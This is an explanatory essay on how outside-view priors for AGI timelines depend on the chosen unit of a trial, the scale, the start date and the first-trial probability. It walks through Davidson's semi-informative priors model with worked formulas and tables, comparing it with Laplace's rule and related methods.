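# How the choice of scale and trial unit drives the outputs of AI timeline priors

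## What has to be chosen before a prior can give a date?

Forecasts of advanced AI usually pair a probability with a year, such as a 10% chance by 2036 or an even chance by 2050. To reach these figures, some forecasters survey AI researchers, some extrapolate from what current systems can do, and some start with a prior, which is a probability distribution they hold before taking some body of evidence into account. In work on AI timelines, the evidence they set aside is mostly about AI itself, such as how the systems work and what they still cannot do.

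Tom Davidson described the exercise through a thought experiment in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report published by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference from which AI researchers usually date their field. Once a year this person hears how many researchers have worked on AI, how much computation they have used, and whether they have reached their goal, but gets no demonstrations, papers or expert opinions. The exercise asks what probability this person should give in 2021 to success by some later year. The answer is a degree of belief, not an objective chance. Davidson offers it as a starting point, so a reader who gets 5% can then ask whether the remaining evidence points higher, lower, or in no clear direction.

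The person in isolation has very little information, but can still measure the history of failure in three ways: as sixty-odd years, as many thousands of researcher-years, or as an enormous rise in the computation that goes into a single system. These measures lead to different forecasts.

### Two models

Davidson's model forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. The model divides the effort to build AGI into trials, each of which might have succeeded. All have failed so far. Davidson assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, so each failure slightly lowers the estimate of that chance. Four inputs determine the forecast: the probability of success on the first trial, how quickly failures lower the estimate, the date from which failures count, and the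 definition of a trial. After averaging over several versions of the model, Davidson estimates about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and finds other plausible inputs give anything from 1% to 18%.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, circulated the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* in 2020. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, Cotra forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast estimates when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies of it were running. Cotra measures training in FLOP (floating-point operations), the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. To estimate how many a transformative model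 would need, Cotra uses the computation that a human brain does while growing up, which gives about 10²⁸ FLOP, and the computation in all nervous systems over the course of evolution, which gives about 10⁴¹. These estimates are thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart. Cotra spreads probability across this range, projects when developers could pay for each amount, and puts the median year at about 2050.

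Davidson defines AGI by what it can do and at what price, while Cotra defines transformative AI by its effect on the world. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes Cotra's approach as an inside view because it rests on the claim that training compute is the main bottleneck to AI progress. Davidson takes an outside view, relying on the track record of other technologies and saying very little about AI. By Epoch AI's tabulation, Davidson's distribution gives its milestone about an 11% chance of arriving before 2050, and Cotra's gives its milestone about 47%. Both models still require spreading probability along an axis without knowing where on it the answer lies.

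### An even spread over what?

When nobody knows a reason to favour one alternative over another, the oldest advice is to give them all equal probability. John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the idea goes back to the founders of probability theory, who took an event's probability to be its share of the possible outcomes. A die has six faces, three of them even, so the chance of an even number is 3/6. The principle can also work well for continuous quantities. If someone drops a needle on a floor with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart, and every position and angle is treated as equally likely, the chance that the needle touches a line is 1/π, or about 32%. People have tried this many times, with results very close to the prediction.

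Van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) presents the needle as one of the cases that favour the principle, then turns to one in which the principle gives conflicting answers. A factory makes perfect cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the chance that a cube has an edge of 1 cm or less? If the probability is spread evenly over edge length, the answer is 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to 4 cm², and an edge of 1 cm means a face of 1 cm², so an even spread over area gives 1/4. Their volumes run up to 8 cm³, so an even spread over volume gives 1/8. The median edge also changes, from 1 cm with an even spread over length to about 1.6 cm with an even spread over volume.

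Changing from centimetres to millimetres, however, leaves the probability the same. The range becomes 20 mm, the small cubes take up 10 mm of it, and the chance is still 1/2. Van Fraassen explains that a constant factor multiplies both the part and the whole, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. Likewise, an AI forecaster who counts in trillions of FLOP will get the same probabilities as one who counts in single FLOP. The probabilities change only when the new scale stretches some parts of the axis more than others, as cubing a length does.

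Most writers on such puzzles reply that the cube question is badly posed, and that one must first learn which quantity the factory varies at random. Van Fraassen objects that this abandons the principle of indifference, which was supposed to give an answer exactly when such information was missing. Schwarz likewise argues in *Simplicity and indifference* that the principle gives equal probability to alternatives that are similar in some respect, and that the hard part is saying what counts as similar. So an even spread is never a neutral default, because drawing one requires deciding which steps along the axis are equal.

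An invented example shows how much the choice of scale can matter for AI. Two forecasters agree that AGI will arrive within thirty years, and that the compute used to train the largest system will grow steadily over that time, tenfold every five years, to a million times its present level. They know nothing else. One spreads the probability evenly over the years, and so gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the next fifteen. The other spreads it evenly over FLOP. After fifteen years compute will have grown a thousandfold, which is only a thousandth of its final level, so this forecaster gives the same fifteen years a chance of about 0.1% and puts half of the probability in the last year and a half.

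Converting a cube's edge length to its volume takes only geometry, but converting FLOP to years depends on how fast people build larger systems, and that rate can change. A forecaster who spreads probability over compute therefore also needs to forecast how compute will grow to get a date.

### Grain, scale and quantity

Three kinds of decision go into the axis, and a careless choice can do much more harm in some than in others.

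Grain is the size of the units into which a forecaster divides a single quantity, such as months or years of calendar time. In a simple model, it affects the forecast even though it shouldn't. Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from the number of past successes and failures. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however a trial is defined. With one-year trials, it implies that the founders of AI should have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. With two-year trials the figure is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%. The founders have the same evidence in each case, but shorter trials fit more attempts into the ten years, and the rule gives early attempts high odds however short they are.

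The solution is to fix the probability for a stretch of time and derive the chance per trial from it. Suppose a forecaster judges that the first 20 years of effort had a 10% chance of success. With Davidson's usual settings, the chance of success is then 1 in 181 for the first year or, if trials last a month, 1 in 2,161 for the first month. Either way, the probability for the first ten years is 5.3%, because there are twelve times as many monthly trials as yearly ones, each with about a twelfth of the chance. Davidson sets the prior this way throughout, with trials small enough that dividing them further changes none of the results. Trial size is therefore a solved problem, provided that the forecaster starts from a judgement about a whole period rather than about "one trial".

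No such repair exists for scale, which is the choice between absolute and proportional steps. Take the researcher-year, one year of work by one researcher. On an absolute scale every researcher-year is one trial, and a field that employs a thousand times as many people runs a thousand times as many trials a year. On a proportional scale a trial is a rise of, say, 1% in all the researcher-years so far. When the total stands at 100, one more researcher-year completes a trial. When it stands at 100,000, the same year of work completes a thousandth of one. (Counting in doublings instead of 1% rises would alter only the grain, since about seventy such rises make a doubling.)

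Choosing a scale means assuming something about how progress works. Davidson prefers proportional steps because he thinks each further 1% rise in the level of AI technology brings roughly as much real progress as the one before, and that nobody in 1956 could have known even the order of magnitude of the effort required. If equal absolute advances were equally likely to produce AGI, each successive 1% rise would be more likely to do so than the last. Davidson doubts this because impressive breakthroughs do not seem to become more frequent with each percentage step, though that impression is open to dispute.

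The symmetry of a problem can sometimes settle the scale. Van Fraassen, following Henri Poincaré and E. T. Jaynes, shows that spreading probability evenly over percentage increases gives matching answers for the length, area and volume of the cubes, as long as the range excludes zero. This works because area and volume are powers of length, but FLOP is not a power of years. When compute grows exponentially, equal percentage steps in compute correspond to equal absolute steps in time, so a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over percentage increases in both will contradict themselves.

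This leaves quantity, the choice of what to count at all. Davidson considers calendar time, researcher-years, and the compute that went into the largest system so far. Counting years needs no data, but it treats 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, as an attempt on a par with 2020. Counting researcher-years makes labour the driver of progress. Counting compute embraces what Davidson calls a "specific hypothesis", that larger training runs are what bring AGI closer. Cotra builds a whole model on that hypothesis, and does not need to choose between the three. For Davidson the choice stays open, and the report works through all of them, each time asking for the probability of AGI by 2036 given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020:

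| What a trial is | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the largest training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central estimate doubles when researcher-years replace calendar years, and nearly doubles again, to 15%, when compute replaces researcher-years. Part of the second increase comes from starting the count later, which Davidson thinks suits compute better than time. Otherwise the author, the deadline and the record of failure are the same in every row.

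## How does a run of failures become a probability of AGI by 2036?

The calendar-year estimates are the easiest to reproduce because they need no data on researchers or computers. AI research began in 1956 and had gone 64 years without producing AGI by the end of 2020, which left 16 years until the end of 2036. The forecaster needs only a rule that turns 64 failures and 16 remaining attempts into a probability.

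### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace found such a rule by asking how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Each new day then shifts belief towards the values that made its outcome likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Without these additions, the next sunrise would be certain after a single sunrise, and an invention that nobody has yet made would have no chance.

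Davidson applies the rule to AGI before replacing it. After 64 failures the chance of success in 2021 is 1/66, so the chance of failure is 65/66. If 2021 passes without AGI, the chance of failure in 2022 is 66/67, and so on. The chance that all 16 years fail is the product:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving only the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%.

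The same rule would have given much higher forecasts in 1956. By the same cancelling, the chance that at least one of the first k trials succeeds is k/(k + 1). This gives the 50% for the first year and the 91% for the first ten, and for the 64 years to 2020 it gives 64/65, or more than 98%. The 20% is the result of updating the 1956 forecast on 64 years of failure. Davidson objects that the founders of AI had good reason for doubt before anyone had failed, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Laplace's rule does not take that reason into account, so its estimates start too high and are still too high in 2020.

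Trial length greatly affects the forecasts for the first ten years, but by 2020 it makes almost no difference. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 192/961 with monthly trials and 8/41 with two-year trials, both within half a percentage point of 20%. Trial length stops mattering only because so many trials have failed that the starting assumption has lost most of its influence. The rule had also implied that AGI was nearly certain to arrive well before 2020, which did not happen.

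### First-trial probability and virtual successes

Davidson keeps the assumption that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, but replaces the even spread over its possible values with a beta distribution. This is a curve between 0 and 1 whose height at p is proportional to p^(v−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), where v is the number of virtual successes and b is the number of virtual failures. These are the imaginary observations used in Laplace's rule, but Davidson lets v and b vary. Laplace's rule sets both to 1, which makes the curve flat.

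This family is convenient because a failed trial multiplies the height of the curve at p by 1 − p, the chance that a trial with that p would fail. The exponent of (1 − p) goes up by one, and the result is another beta distribution with one more failure in it. Forecasting the next trial then means dividing successes by all observations, real and virtual. Before any real trial this fraction is v/(v + b), the first-trial probability, which Davidson writes as 1/N. After n failures it has fallen to:

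1/(N + n/v)

N sets where the estimate starts, and v, the number of virtual successes, sets how fast failures lower it. If N is 100 and 50 years of work have failed, the chance for the next year has dropped from 1/100 to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and to 1/105 with ten.

Davidson finds both extremes unreasonable. Someone who expected a 1% chance each year should not be very surprised by 50 years of failure, so a cut to 1/600 is too large. But a hundred failures have only about a 37% chance of happening if the yearly chance is 1%, so they should lower the estimate by more than they do with ten virtual successes. Davidson settles on between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes and mostly uses 1.

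The number of virtual successes is a judgement about how much a forecaster knew at the start about the difficulty of AGI, and a higher number means more confidence. The choice matters little for 2036. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, half a virtual success gives a 3.6% chance of AGI by 2036, one gives 4.2% and ten give 5.1%. It matters more for distant dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, going from one virtual success to a half lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

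### The working formula

With v = 1 the whole calculation fits on one line. After n failures the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(N + n) and fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure for m further trials, and cancelling as before, gives (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). The probability P that at least one of the m trials succeeds is whatever is left over:

P = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

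With n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379 (4.2%) for N = 300 and 16/179 (8.9%) for N = 100. Both match Davidson's values. Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's 16/81.

Before any failures, P reaches one half when m equals N − 1, so N − 1 is the forecaster's initial median for the number of trials until AGI. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds of AGI within 299 years, or by 2255. Each failure adds one trial to the median remaining wait, which had grown to 363 years by the end of 2020.

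Putting different values of N into the formula shows how much of the forecast comes from the failures and how much from the starting point:

| First-trial probability (one-year trials) | AGI within the first 100 years, as seen in 1956 | AGI within the first 16 years, as seen in 1956 | AGI in the 16 years to 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 25% | 12% |
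| 1/100 | 50% | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.53% | 0.52% |

A run of failures lowers an optimistic forecast much more than a sceptical one. After 64 failures, the probability under Laplace's rule falls by 74 percentage points, while that of a forecaster who began at 1/1000 falls by about a tenth of a point, because this forecaster expected those failures. Anyone who counts each calendar year as a trial and puts AGI by 2036 well below 5% must therefore have believed, before the work began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Davidson likewise concludes that decades of failed attempts are a good reason to distrust very short timelines but cannot by themselves justify a very low probability.

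The formula also caps P at m/(n + m), because N − 1 cannot be negative. This cap is the share of all trials, from the start of the count to the deadline, that are still in the future. Counting calendar years from 1956, that share is 16/80, so with one virtual success the forecast cannot exceed 20%, however easy AGI looked in 1956. The cap rises only if a larger share of the trials lies ahead, which can happen when trials measure researcher-years or compute instead of calendar years.

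The algebra also shows why grain drops out once a forecaster fixes the probability for a whole period. With monthly trials instead of yearly ones, n and m become twelve times larger. If the median stays at 299 years, N − 1 becomes twelve times larger as well, and the twelves cancel:

12m/(12(N − 1) + 12n + 12m) = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

The factor cancels whenever a change of trial unit multiplies all three terms by the same number. It doesn't cancel when the forecaster switches from years to researcher-years, because a year in the 2020s includes far more research than a year in the 1950s, so n and m grow by different factors.

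### Where the 1/300 comes from

That leaves the forecaster to choose N, the input that affects the answer most. Davidson looks for groups of past or present projects that resemble the attempt to build AGI, judges how likely success was over some period in each group, and calculates the N that gives that probability. For instance, a 25% chance within a century means 100/(N − 1 + 100) = 1/4, so N = 301.

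Davidson considers the most informative group to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists eleven that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out projects that failed, he uses a conservative estimate of a 25% chance in the first 100 years, which gives the 1/300. An optimistic estimate, a 50% chance within 50 years, gives 1/50. Davidson thinks it would be hard to defend less than a 3% chance in a century, which puts the lower limit at about 1/3000.

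Two other groups serve mainly as upper limits. Davidson supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and that it would be surprising for even half of one to arrive within ten years. From this he derives a first-trial probability below 1/100. For the second group, very few developments in history have changed work and society as much as AGI might. Counting two of them, and assuming that they were likelier in years of faster technological progress, gives an upper limit of 1/130. The remaining group has the best data but is the least relevant. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, studied how long famous mathematical conjectures stayed open and found that an unsolved one had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year.

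Davidson combines these by judgement and favours a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher". On the calendar count, this gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036, with 4% as the central value. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three in either direction. The report's reviewers proposed other comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and making cheap gold from lead, and the time from the first idea of flight to the Wright brothers. Either comparison could lead to a much smaller number.

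The upper limits exclude only the most optimistic values and the conjectures count for little, so the central estimate depends on one judgement, that the founders of AI should have given themselves a 25% chance of success within a century. That was a reasonable belief in 1956, but so were 10% and 50%, which would give a 1.6% and a 9% probability of AGI by 2036. The judgement is also expressed in years, so Davidson's comparison with the 75 years that other fields needed works only if a year of AI research counts for about as much as a year of research in those fields, however many people each employed.

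### When the count starts

The 64 in the formula depends on the year when failures begin to count. Davidson calls this the regime start-time and defines it as the date before which the absence of AGI provides very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. The natural choice is 1956, when a field with the explicit aim of building intelligent machines began. Other candidates are around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols; 1945, the date of the first digital computer; and around 2000, when a machine that could do as much computation as a human brain first cost no more than a billion dollars.

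If the first-trial probability is 1/300, these dates change the forecast only moderately. Counting from 2000 gives 4.8%, from 1945 gives 4.1%, and from 1650 gives 2.3%. A late start makes a larger difference when the first-trial probability is higher, because each failure then lowers the estimate more. At 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast from 8.9% to 12%.

One could also argue that the failures go back to 5000 BC, because people have tried to save labour for as long as there have been societies, and AGI would be the end point of that effort. Counting each year since then as a trial adds almost 7,000 failures and lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whether the first-trial probability is 1/50 or 1/1000.

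This calculation implausibly gives a year in the Bronze Age the same chance of producing AGI as a year in the 1990s. Davidson therefore tries three ways of giving ancient years less weight. The first uses world population, assuming that twice as many people make twice as much progress. The second uses the annual percentage growth of the world economy. The third uses the annual percentage growth of French output per head as a stand-in for technological progress in the leading countries. France has usable records and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. In each case, Davidson sets the average weight of the years from 1956 to 2020 at one trial and adds up the trials before 1956.

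| How to count the years from 5000 BC to 1956 | Trials before 1956 | AGI by 2036, first-trial probability 1/300 | AGI by 2036, first-trial probability 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year equally | almost 7,000 | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| By world population | 168 | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| By economic growth | 220 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| By technological progress | 139 | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Not at all | 0 | 4.2% | 8.9% |

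The three weighted answers are close, and Davidson concludes that even a very early start has little effect on the forecast once the weights are sensible. With one virtual success, this is because failures before 1956 add to N in the formula. A first-trial probability of 1/100 with 139 failures before 1956 gives exactly the same forecast as a 1956 start with a first-trial probability of 1/239.

But the top row differs from the others by more than a factor of ten, and no fact about the calendar justifies that difference. A forecaster who counts a year in 3000 BC as a small fraction of a year in 1990 needs a view about what makes AGI more likely, such as the number of people alive or the rate at which technology improves. A forecaster who counts plain calendar years avoids the question only because the count begins in 1956.

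Davidson's weights also don't extend to the years after 2020, each of which still counts as one trial. World population averaged a little over five billion between 1956 and 2020 and will probably average more than eight billion between 2021 and 2036. Weighting those 16 years by population would make them count as about 25 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast would be roughly 4.5%, well above the 2.9% in the table and slightly above the estimate that ignores everything before 1956.

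### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

Many people reject this model because they find it hard to say what the first trial at building AGI was, and harder to give it a probability that then applies to every later trial. Most inventions do not look like a series of attempts with the same chance of success. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without making an electric light bulb, because they had no steady current or good vacuum pump. Once both existed, the work resembled repeated trials, and Thomas Edison's laboratory tested thousands of plant fibres as filaments. A constant chance of success per trial fits that search fairly well, but it does not fit the long history that made the search possible.

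The complaint about the first trial is easier to answer, because the model does not need trials. If a forecaster makes them shorter and shorter while holding the median fixed, the first-trial probability shrinks towards zero and no single trial matters. This leaves a length of time, M, which is the median wait that the forecaster expected at the start. The formula becomes P = m/(M + n + m), with all three in years, and the chance that AGI takes more than t years of effort is M/(M + t). With M at about 300 years, the chance is 50% that AGI takes longer than 300 years, 33% that it takes longer than 600, and 3% that it takes longer than 10,000. Davidson defends the model in this form, as a probability distribution over total effort that one can judge directly, without believing in a sequence of coin flips.

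The objection to the constant chance still applies after this change. However small the trials are, the distribution is highest at the start, which makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI to arrive. Davidson agrees that this is wrong and offers two remedies. One is to start the count later, say in 1966, if AGI had no real chance of arriving in the first ten years. The other is to use a model in which several steps must be finished in sequence, so that the chance of success is close to zero at first, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. Davidson set both kinds of model to give the same probability of AGI in the first 100 years, and found that after a few decades their yearly chances differed by less than a factor of two.

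The two models agree because neither contains any information about how many steps remain, and each allows that only one does. Someone who knew that three independent parts of AGI were still missing after 64 years, and who used Laplace's rule to give each a 20% chance by 2036, would put the chance of getting all three at only 0.8%. The light-bulb objection is therefore strongest for people who think they can see which parts are missing, which is knowledge Davidson deliberately leaves out.

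Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, had already addressed the same difficulty by forecasting a different event, the point when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains. They compare this to a plane starting to taxi to the runway. A steady small chance per year is easier to believe for this event than for AGI itself, because researchers could see the path clearly long before they reach the end of it. For the time until this event, they propose a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed curve in which the chance of waiting past a given time depends only on the ratio of that time to the time already waited. In the version they prefer, something that has not happened after 20 years has a 50% chance of happening in the next 20, and something that has not happened after 30 years has the same chance of happening in the next 30. One of their arguments for this shape is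 Laplace's rule with an unknown rate of success.

They also conclude that a Pareto distribution calls for "a much greater emphasis on short-term strategies" than a more symmetrical curve with the same median, because it puts more weight on the near future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reproduces this conclusion in its announcement, *New Paper* (2013).

Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil (2022) arrived at the same curve in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, while repairing the rule for general use. They imagine two seismologists who have recorded ten years without an earthquake and want the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches one half. In general, after T years without an event, the chance of a further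 t years without one is 1/(1 + t/T). For AGI, after 64 years without success, this gives an 80% chance of continued failure over the next 16 years and a 20% chance of success.

That 20% is the same as the ceiling from the working formula, because the time-invariant rule is the working formula with the median M set to zero. Setting M to zero removes the dependence on grain, but it also discards every reason for doubt apart from the failures. After one year of AI research, the rule would have given AGI an even chance of arriving in the second year, and after one day, an even chance of arriving the next day. Expecting a month-old building to stand for only one more month is the same mistake, since most buildings last far longer than a month. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short, and they recommend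 an approach like Davidson's for such cases.

AGI is a case of this kind if a 300-year median was sensible in 1956. The 64-year record is short compared with 300 years, so the starting judgement still determines most of the answer. No method of dividing up time can supply that judgement, because M is itself a length of time and has to come from knowledge of how long such projects take.

When each calendar year counts as one trial, the years already spent and the years left before the deadline always add up to 80, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is the number of years left divided by 379. It was 4.2% at the end of 2020, and after five more years without AGI it would be 11/379, or 2.9%. Each year without AGI lowers the chance by about a quarter of a percentage point, however many researchers joined the field that year.

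## What changes when researcher-years are counted instead of calendar years?

In rough calculations, Davidson supposes that ten people worked on AI in 1956, and he cites a count of 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019. Counting calendar years treats each of those years as one trial. Counting researcher-years instead gives more weight to periods when the field grows quickly, and it raises Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to about 8%. The size of the change depends on how much each additional researcher adds to progress, and Davidson bases his view of that on economics.

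### From researchers to trials

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research improves technology, which Davidson applies to AI:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how much each researcher achieves. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, for example by giving them better software tools, and if φ is below zero, earlier discoveries slow researchers down, perhaps because people have already found the easy ideas.

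To get from this equation to a trial, Davidson assumes that φ is less than 1 and that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, δ L A^(φ−1). If φ were 1, this rate would be δL, and a workforce ten times as large would make technology grow ten times as fast. But during the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate, so Jones argued for values of φ below 1.

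The derivation then takes three steps. First, move the A terms to the left:

A^(−φ) dA/dt = δ L

Next, add up both sides over time. The number of researchers at work, added up over the years, is the total of researcher-years so far, R:

A^(1−φ) / (1−φ) = δ R

Finally, solve for A, where k is a positive constant:

A = k R^m, with m = 1/(1−φ)

A 1% rise in R multiplies A by 1.01^m, whether R is 100 or 100,000. If φ is 0.5, then m is 2 and A rises by 2.01%. If φ is −1, then m is 1/2 and A rises by about 0.5%. For a given φ, every 1% rise in R raises A by the same percentage, so the chance of AGI is the same each time too. This is why Davidson defines a trial as a 1% rise in total researcher-years. He does not need to know φ, only that it is below 1 and stays constant.

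This trial definition assumes that accumulated research drives progress and that each researcher-year adds less as total research grows. A field that grows by 11% a year doubles its total about every six and a half years, and each doubling contains the same number of trials. If the workforce stopped growing, each trial would take longer than the last, because a year of work would be a shrinking percentage of the total.

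The evidence for a φ below 1 comes from the economy as a whole, but an OpenAI measurement cited by Davidson allows a rough check for AI. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44. If A stands for this efficiency and total AI researcher-years grew by 11% a year, the total roughly doubled while A doubled about five times, so φ is about 0.8. If the total grew by 21% a year, φ is about 0.65. Both values are below 1, but they rest on a single benchmark and on guesses about how fast the field grew.

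### Why not count researcher-years one by one?

The more obvious trial is one researcher-year, on an absolute scale. Davidson also tries a compromise that defines a trial as a 1% increase in the number of researchers working in a given calendar year, so the number of trials in a year is proportional to the logarithm of that year's workforce. The last column of the table shows how many of the trials between 1956 and 2036 come after 2020, assuming the field grows by 11% a year from ten researchers in 1956.

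| What a trial is | Where extra research has diminishing returns | Trials per year in a steadily growing field | Share of trials after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | Nowhere | Rise exponentially | 81% |
| A 1% rise in the researchers at work in a year | Within each year | Rise by equal amounts | About 30% |
| A 1% rise in all researcher-years so far | Within and across years | Constant | 20% |

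At 11% growth a year, total research grows 5.3-fold between 2020 and 2036, so 4.3/5.3, or 81%, of the researcher-years completed by 2036 come after 2020. With one virtual success, this share is also the highest forecast consistent with the record of failure. Counting each researcher-year as a trial, instead of each calendar year, therefore raises the ceiling from 20% to 81%. On the proportional scale, the ceiling stays at 20% for any steady growth rate because every year brings the same number of trials.

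Davidson rejects the absolute scale for three reasons, and they are not equally good.

Davidson first argues that the absolute scale fits Jones's equation badly. If every 1% rise in A has the same chance of producing AGI, then equal chances per researcher-year require φ to be exactly 1, and no evidence supports that value. He mentions that one could instead assume that equal absolute rises in A are equally likely to produce AGI. But he leaves out that this requires φ to be exactly 0, because only then does A rise in proportion to R. Under either assumption, the absolute scale depends on one precise value of φ, while the proportional scale works for any value below 1.

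Davidson's second reason is that the absolute scale gives too confident a forecast of when AGI will arrive. He says it puts almost all of the probability within one or two orders of magnitude of effort and, when effort grows exponentially, most of it within about 20 years. The formula from the calendar count supports a weaker version of this claim. It gives a 25% chance of success by a third of the median number of trials and a 75% chance by three times the median, so half of the probability lies within a factor of 9 in total research. At 11% growth, the field covers that factor in about 21 years. A forecaster in 1956 whose median was 2050 would therefore have to give AGI an even chance of arriving between about 2040 and 2060. "Almost all" is too strong, however, because two orders of magnitude hold 82% of the probability, and the field needs 44 years to cover them.

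The proportional scale has the opposite fault. With Davidson's central settings, it gives a 25% chance that AGI needs more than 10^16 times the 1956 research total. If the 1956 total was around a hundred researcher-years, that is more research than eight billion people could do in a hundred million years. Davidson calculates that if the number of researchers grew by 12.9% a year until 2100 and then stayed constant, there would be a 28% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years. He considers it convenient that this scale leaves so much room for very long waits, but in practice it gives a large probability to AGI never arriving, on top of the 10% that his final estimate sets aside for AGI being impossible.

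The last objection is that, on the absolute scale, the yearly chance of success would never fall while research effort grew exponentially. At 11% growth, it would still be about 10% a year after 1,000 years without AGI, which Davidson finds unreasonable. But 1,000 years of 11% growth cannot happen, since it would multiply the workforce by about 10^45. In each of those years the field would also do a tenth of all the research it had ever done. Once the workforce levels off, the yearly chance falls on the absolute scale too. This objection gives little reason to prefer one scale to the other.

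### Carrying over the first-trial probability

To turn a 25% chance of AGI within the first century into a chance per 1% increase in total research, Davidson needs a typical growth rate for the fields behind that judgement. He uses 4.3% a year, which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate was the average growth in the effective number of US researchers between 1930 and 2014. AI would have grown at this rate if it had kept a constant share of US research. For AI's actual growth he uses 11% a year, because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by 11.4% a year over two decades.

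He then sets the chance per trial so that a field growing by 4.3% a year gets the same probabilities as on the calendar count. AI gets a higher forecast only because it has grown faster, at 11% a year. A field growing by 4.3% completes about 4.2 successive 1% increases in a year, while AI completes about 10.5. A year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half years of research in a typical field.

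On the calendar count with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the odds of AGI within the first n years were n to 299. Counting researcher-years multiplies these odds by 2.5. For the first century they rise from 100 to 299, a probability of 25%, to 248 to 299, which is 45%. The record of failure grows by the same factor. The 64 years to 2020 become 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40:

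40/(299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8.0%

Davidson's researcher-year calculation gives 7.9%. A calendar count would give the same answer with a first-trial probability of about 1/122, which is within the 1/1000 to 1/100 range he considered reasonable. So when growth is steady, switching from years to proportional researcher-years has the same effect as assuming AGI was easier from the start.

The result depends on both growth rates. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for different rates of actual growth, assumed to hold from 1956 to 2036:

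| Expected growth | First-trial probability (one-year trials) | Actual 3% | Actual 7% | Actual 11% | Actual 16% | Actual 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 1/100 | 7.3% | 11% | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| 4.3% | 1/300 | 3.2% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 9.7% | 11% |
| 4.3% | 1/1000 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| 8.6% | 1/300 | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% | 7.6% |

Davidson gets his low estimate of 2% from a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and 7% growth, and his high estimate of 15% from 1/100 and 16% growth. Faster growth has a limited effect because it adds past failures as well as future attempts. Raising growth from 3% to 21% multiplies the number of trials by more than six, but raises the central forecast only from 3.2% to 11%.

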